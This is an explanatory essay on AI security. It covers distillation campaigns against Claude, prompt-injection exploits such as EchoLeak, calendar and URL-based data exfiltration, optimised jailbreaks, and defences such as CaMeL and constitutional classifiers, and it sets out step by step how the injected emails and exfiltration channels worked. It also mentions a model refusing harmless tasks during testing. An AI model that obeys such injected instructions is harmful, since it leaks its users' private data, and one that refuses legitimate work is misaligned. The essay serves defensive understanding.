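In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Company-specific evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
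| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. It prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces training examples for a reasoning model. The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access and replace each banned account with a new one. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic.

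Anthropic says it also compared IP addresses, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It expresses high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it published descriptions of the evidence rather than the records. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but this is limited evidence because many legitimate customers also switch quickly to a better model. Metadata that identifies individual employees would be much stronger evidence.

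Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. It also has a political one, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. But others have made similar accusations. On 12 February, OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models (Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). According to Just Security, Google documented similar attempts against Gemini. On 8 September, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies, among them the three that Anthropic had accused in February (Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026)).

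Tom's Hardware reported that China has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. Critics also point out that US developers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. This is a fair objection to the companies' moral complaint, especially since researchers have extracted large parts of some copyrighted novels from their models, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place.

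### Larger campaigns and rerouted customers

The practice continued after the February disclosure. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, covering periods of different lengths in 2026.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
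| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answered some Kimi customers with Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Relayed selected customers' requests to Claude and recovered its hidden reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up captured reasoning and to grade other models' answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' chats through Claude |

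Alibaba's total is more than nine times the combined figure for all three companies in February. The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company.

Distillation can also expose private chats. During one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude while the customers believed that Kimi was answering. One customer, an engineer working for a Chinese state-owned enterprise, disclosed internal code and working login details from several companies. Anthropic evidently examined some of this material, so the material reached a foreign company without the engineer's knowledge.

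The number of exchanges measures how much data a company collected, but not how much its models improved. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured this dependence across China's AI industry. Anthropic also reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which makes a real benefit likely. The best test would be to train the same student model with and without the collected data, but only the accused companies can do that with their own models.

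### Defences and what they cost users

Rate limits are a poor defence against this kind of distillation. In the February campaigns, the average account sent about 700 requests in total. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through at least 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 a day per account. A programmer whose coding agent runs all day could plausibly make that many requests, so a limit strict enough to stop Alibaba would also interrupt legitimate work.

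Hiding the model's reasoning is a more effective defense against copying. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are valuable training data because they contain information the answer leaves out. Providers now often show users only a summary. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this with Claude, whose interface returned a coded reference to the full reasoning so that later requests could build on it. They saved these references and had Claude turn them back into text in a new session.

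Anthropic and OpenAI have both since strengthened this protection. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic estimated that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier exchange. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. OpenAI's figure is more informative because its attackers adapted to the defence, although the test covered only one way of extracting the reasoning. Anthropic's estimate depends on how much of the remaining extraction the company can detect. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that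 Anthropic doesn't know how long its protection will withstand new techniques.

Hiding a model's reasoning also prevents legitimate users from checking a summary against the reasoning that produced the answer, which matters when the answer is wrong. It affects researchers too. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that prominent early work on reasoning used Gemini's visible traces before Google hid them. Anthropic also stopped new accounts on its developer interface from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because this was a common way of making Claude reveal it, and some developers had to rewrite their software. A competitor can still train a student model on the final answers and on the actions that an agent takes.

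Account checks make fraud harder. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because distillers most often used these routes, so honest students and small companies now face more checks too. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans users who don't provide it. Some people must therefore give up their anonymity to keep using a chatbot. The checks do not stop an intruder who uses an access key stolen from a verified company.

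Providers detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts that all target one ability. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to single requests, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests could be wrongly blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, so customers may pay for requests blocked by mistake. Comparing requests across accounts also requires the provider to keep some record of them, which conflicts with the early deletion that protects private chats.

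Stronger safeguards at one company can also shift the problem to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's own Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's best model. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusations. US companies have begun to share information about such campaigns, which should make it harder to switch providers.

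Copying from resold transcripts is harder to stop, because the original conversations may have come from real customers with valid accounts and ordinary questions. A provider could still test the student model for signs of copying, since training on watermarked text from the teacher can leave detectable traces.

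## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker has to query a model to extract a novel from it or copy its behaviour, but EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have exposed company data to people with no access to the assistant. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats, and only people inside the organisation can use it. But anyone can email an employee, and researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, showed that a single email could cause Copilot to pass internal data to an outsider.

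The attack was a prompt injection, with the hostile instructions hidden in the email. It was also "zero-click", meaning the employee did not have to click on anything, only ask Copilot a question as usual.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections. The researchers got past it by writing the email as a request to its human recipient, without mentioning AI.

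Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Because Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, the researchers wrote a long email covering many common office topics, so that it was likely to match many questions. Once retrieved, the email's text was in the model's context alongside internal documents and the earlier conversation. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that context.

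Copilot could not send the stolen data directly to an outsider, so the researchers had it include a picture in its answer, with the data written into the picture's web address. Browsers load pictures automatically, and the request for this one would have carried the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser also loaded pictures only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside pages on request.

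The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

### Severity, repair and victims

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

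Security specialists rate the severity of such flaws from 0 to 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave this one 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Customers could hardly have checked this themselves, because the attack would have left little for them to see.

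EchoLeak was a demonstration without victims, so Reddy and Gujral go too far when they call it the first known case of an attacker "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production system. The basic method was not new either. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the disclosure that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products, and he called EchoLeak an "extended variant" of them (Willison 2025). Copilot had been one of these products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A hostile email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the user had to click that link. EchoLeak needed no click, so a careful employee had no chance to stop the attack.

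### Instructions and data in one stream

Copilot's model receives Microsoft's standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around an outside email and train the model to treat the text between them as information rather than instructions. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to treat the marked text this way. The model's design doesn't prevent that text from affecting its behavior.

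Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command. They can't do the same with an ordinary language model, because it has no separate input for data.

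*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of what this means for assistants that read outside material. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could place instructions where a model would later retrieve them, which they called indirect prompt injection. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They compared letting a model process such text to running a stranger's program. In one test, text on a web page that was invisible to human readers took control of Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page. They also warned that email assistants could leak personal data or forward hostile instructions to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

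Filters have trouble with such attacks because the same sentence can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote it and what the user wants, which a classifier often can't tell from the wording. For example, "Please send the latest figures to this address" is an ordinary request to a colleague, and a user may well want an assistant to act on it.

### What it costs to remove each condition

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", such an injection can steal data only when the system has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, but each serves a purpose.

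An assistant without access to private data has nothing to leak, but it also can't answer questions about the user's work. A company can limit the damage from a leak by giving the assistant access to fewer files. It could also have the assistant read outside emails in a separate session that cannot see internal documents. The assistant could then still summarize the emails, but it couldn't, for example, check a customer's complaint against the contract on file.

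Removing untrusted content would mean excluding everything from outside the organisation. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot in some contexts, but acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. For someone in sales or customer service, it would miss most of the emails that matter. Excluding external communications would not be completely safe either, since employees copy outside text into internal documents.

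For an assistant that only answers questions, closing the outward channel is usually the least disruptive option. Amazon did this with its business assistant, Amazon Q, which stopped displaying links after researchers found a similar flaw. Users lose some convenience, such as links to sources, but keep the answers. Finding every channel is difficult. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service, and an attack on Google's Gemini used a calendar. In The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), the security company Miggo describes how instructions in a meeting invitation made Gemini summarise the user's private meetings and write the summary into a new calendar event. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

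In 2025, researchers at Radware found that hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent add data from the user's inbox to a web address and open it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not have seen it on its own network. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from changing the addresses it was given. One of the researchers, Zvika Babo, got round this by supplying ready-made addresses that each stood for one character, so that ChatGPT could spell out the data by opening them in order. This worked because any choice that an attacker can observe can carry information, even if the assistant writes nothing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Babo reported the flaw in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

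Agents make this even harder, because many of them exist to send emails, post messages or fill in forms. They can also cause harm without all three conditions, since an attacker who wants an agent to delete a file or make a payment does not need it to reveal anything.

### Training models to resist

If all three conditions must remain, a developer can train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved material. This leaves the assistant's abilities largely intact, and the best models have improved quickly. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published the results in July 2026 in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, and Schneier (2026) quotes the main figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The table gives the chance that at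 least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, but TechFeed reports that it designed the test with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The test contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. A review of a later system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports a further improvement.

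A rate of 0.2% is low for one email, but emails cost almost nothing to send. If real attacks worked as often as those in the test, about two in every thousand would succeed. A determined attacker could also do better than a fixed set of attacks by adapting to the model.

The rate also depends on what the agent is doing, so an assistant's score on one kind of task is poor evidence about another. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a system through the screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. VentureBeat puts the rate for 200 attempts at 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

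Added safeguards for agents that use a web browser reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% of attempts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. The result is weaker than the headline suggests, because even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

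*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants looking for new attacks made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

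Other defences assume that some injections will fool the model and restrict what happens next. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

The first model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the retrieved material. It writes a short program that lists the steps to take. The second model reads the emails and documents, for example to summarise them or find a date, but it can't use any tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks this record against security policies, such as a rule that private data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

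Suppose a user asks to send a colleague a summary of this week's emails about a project. The first model plans three steps: search the mailbox, have the second model summarise the results, and send the summary to the colleague. A hostile email can distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends the contract to a stranger, because the plan was complete before any model read the email.

Fixing the plan in advance would not have been enough to stop EchoLeak. The data left through a picture in the answer, and almost any plan legitimately ends by showing the user an answer. The second model could still have written the picture's address into its summary. CaMeL would have blocked this only if its policy treated outside pictures and links as ways of sending data out. Someone therefore still has to identify these channels, but the software can then enforce the policy however the email is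 worded.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well CaMeL works when several agents share a task. They found that its protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. In one experiment, CaMeL protected each of three agents individually. The researchers planted an instruction in a database, then asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The main agent obtained the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a third agent for delivery. The first two agents treated the planted instruction as data, but the third received it as part of the main agent's orders and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

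The researchers closed this gap with multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and data between agents separately and stops outside data from entering the instructions. They tested both versions without security policies, on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks per model.

| Model | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
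| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The "Attacks" columns show how many attacks succeeded, and the "Tasks" columns show how many harmless tasks the agents completed. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, but GPT-4.1 then completed less than a third as many tasks as before. Most failures occurred because CaMeL sets the plan in advance. An agent often learns only from an email or a search result that it needs to take another step, and CaMeL does not let it add one. A request such as "do what Anna asks in her message" conflicts with planning in advance.

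Success rates generally fell less for stronger models. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the test. On the tasks without refusals, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version. The trend did not fully hold on a second set of tasks, about industrial equipment, where multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 79.5% but Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%.

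With GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed by a fifth and brought no measured gain in security, because the model already had a perfect security score. That score more likely reflects the age of the attacks than real immunity. In the test that Anthropic used, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the perfect score as general robustness. CaMeL may still be useful for a modern model because its protection does not depend on whether the model recognises an attack.

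Even with that protection, hostile text can still falsify a summary or determine which of several planned steps the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that the software can lose track of where some data came from, so a flaw in the program could break the guarantee. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which also controls where information may flow.

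An assistant that reads strangers' emails should combine the two approaches. Training reduces the number of successful injections with little loss of usefulness. Fixed limits make the most sense for actions that would do serious damage, such as sending files outside the company, where even a 0.2% failure rate is too high.

### Later attacks

In June 2026, a year after the EchoLeak disclosure, the security company Varonis disclosed another Copilot flaw, which it called SearchLeak. The hostile input came in a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary filters were unlikely to flag it. One click could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft classed the flaw as critical but scored it at 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).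 Microsoft has since mitigated it.

The problem also affects AI agents from other companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July, and traces all four attacks to the same flaw. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

Researchers found all of these flaws, but criminals are now developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Alibaba Cloud has also used the technique. In December 2026, the company said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from their users' computers and for the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).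 An agent that obeyed them would still have disclosed its user's data.

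## Inputs optimised to defeat a model's safeguards

Researchers wrote the hostile email in EchoLeak by hand. An attacker can also have a computer search for an input that makes a model fail, by trying many small changes and keeping those that bring the failure closer. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The best-known early ones were altered pictures that fooled image classifiers, and attackers now use the same idea to find jailbreaks.

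### Why tiny changes can fool a model

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs, including one of a school bus, so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. An image classifier that had recognised the originals then labelled the altered versions as ostriches. In the form that most researchers now use, the attacker's task is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

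Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the change. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps each colour value close to the original, for example within 1/255 of the full range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The attacker changes the picture to raise the loss, without altering the weights that training adjusts to lower it.

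Anyone who has the weights can calculate how the loss responds to each colour value. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that it is often enough to move every value once, by $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The effects are tiny but they add up. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the wrong label's score, relative to the right one's, rises by only 0.01 when one value changes by its full range. Changing all the values by 1/255 in the worst direction then raises it by

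$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

This multiplies the odds of the wrong label relative to the right one by more than 350. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.015. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on a deliberate, invisible change.

### Searching through text

Zou and colleagues (2023) brought this method to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They added a string of tokens $s$ to a forbidden request $q$, and searched for the string that made a chosen response $y$, such as an agreement to help, as likely as possible:

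$$\max_{s}\; \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid q, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The same product of token probabilities measures whether a memorised passage can be extracted, but here the attacker changes the prompt to increase it.

The search is much harder for text than for pictures because a colour value can change by a tiny amount, while no token lies between "cat" and "car". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can calculate which way those numbers should move. Usually no real token matches the result, and the nearest one may have a quite different effect. There are also too many possible strings to try them all, so Zou and colleagues used the calculation only to suggest promising replacements, then tested them on the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard run takes 500 steps with 512 tests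 each, or 256,000 tests for one string of 20 tokens. Even with that many tests, the paper describes such methods as unreliable for text.

Some inputs also work on models they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this with classifiers that differed in design or training data. One explanation is that models trained on similar data rely on the same faint patterns, which help to predict the label but which people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They altered pictures so that one model put them in the wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new classifier on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier still recognised ordinary pictures far better than chance.

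Zou and colleagues optimised their adversarial strings on open-weight models and found that they often worked on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude 2. The open models included Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, so a model trained on another model's output may share its weaknesses. An attacker can thus run the compute-intensive search unobserved on a downloaded model, then try the result on a commercial one.

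### Twelve defences tested again

Developers have proposed many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and have usually tested them on collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used adaptive attacks to retest twelve of these defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

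Each attack repeated the same cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next input. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways: with calculations from the model's weights, a language model they trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model altered earlier attempts, and people. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

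The table covers seven defences tested on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the automated search, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
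|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

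The other five defences did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported success rate of 2%, which the search raised to 96%. The rate reached 98% against RPO, an optimised safety instruction, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case tested, as did Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

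The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly why fixed tests mislead. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, even without a defence, so a developer who used only that test would have concluded that the model needed none. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting, a defence based on prompting, lowered that figure to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that such defences add nothing. They expect that more attempts would raise the figure again. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but Gemini completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

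People did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best individual among those who tried all 29 also beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

As with privacy tests, a failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Developers should attack their own defences with full knowledge of how they work and a generous budget, and make it easy for outsiders to try. They also need to check apparent successes by hand, because automated graders are models too, and an attack program can learn to fool the grader without defeating the defence.

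The study has two limits. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large resources because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They also left out CaMeL and similar systems, which fix the plan in advance, because the attacks would have been bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. The results are therefore strong evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising an attack, but much weaker evidence against defences that restrict what a deceived model can do.

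### Erased concepts and protected art

Developers of image generators sometimes try to erase a concept from a finished model, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or a living artist's style. Fu, Ren and colleagues report in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) that existing methods often work with ordinary prompts but fail when a user describes the concept indirectly. Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) and found optimised inputs that brought the erased concepts back without changing the weights. The models could still draw the concepts but had lost the link between them and certain words, much as language models can retain a text after unlearning.

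Fu and colleagues propose a method, SCORE, and claim to prove that no prompt can recover a concept it has erased. SCORE trains the generator until a second network cannot tell from the pictures whether the prompt mentioned the concept. But their proof assumes that the pictures carry no trace of the concept under any prompt, which is what they need to prove. Training can establish this only for the prompts used in training, and an attacker will look for others.

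Artists have used adversarial examples to protect themselves. Glaze, which Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns a different style from the one people see. Their later tool, Nightshade, poisons the training data, so that a model which learns from enough altered pictures of dogs may draw something else when a user asks for a dog. Both tools solve the same kind of problem as Szegedy and colleagues did, which is to find a change that people hardly notice but that strongly affects a model.

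This makes the artist a defender who has to move first. *LightShed* (Foerster and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection. It also worked against some similar tools it had not been trained on. Unlike a company, which can update its filters whenever a new attack appears, an artist cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Glaze and Nightshade may still deter a developer who doesn't bother to clean the data, but artists should not count on them to protect work for years.

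### Classifiers around the model

Commercial developers increasingly use separate classifiers to monitor conversations and block them if necessary. Anthropic's version is the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many example questions and answers for each category, and software translated them, reworded them and put them in the form of known jailbreaks. The researchers trained one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. The output classifier checks the answer token by token and can stop it partway through.

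"Constitutional Classifiers" describes a defence against universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. The paper argues that an amateur would need one to make a weapon, since the work involves many steps and an amateur can't tell which answers are wrong. The researchers offered outside testers up to $15,000 to get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found a method that got it to answer all ten in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

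That prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, across 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs by 23.7%. In a public test that February, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Four participants then got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

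Willison criticised the choice of target, because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap in the safeguards. Testers obtained some harmful information from the prototype. Sharma and colleagues' argument is reasonable for weapons that take many steps to build, but weaker where a single answer can do serious harm.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor. The old output classifier evaluated answers without the questions, and testers had found ways to exploit this. The new system evaluates both together. A probe, which is a detector that uses very little compute, first checks the model's internal numbers while it writes and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. The table compares the two systems with two intermediate designs. A serious vulnerability here means an attack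 that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
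| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the old system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05% with the new one. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the improvement look larger.

The evidence for better security is also weaker than it appears in the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the old system's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system. Experts outside the programme found some in the version with two classifiers in sequence, though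 they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

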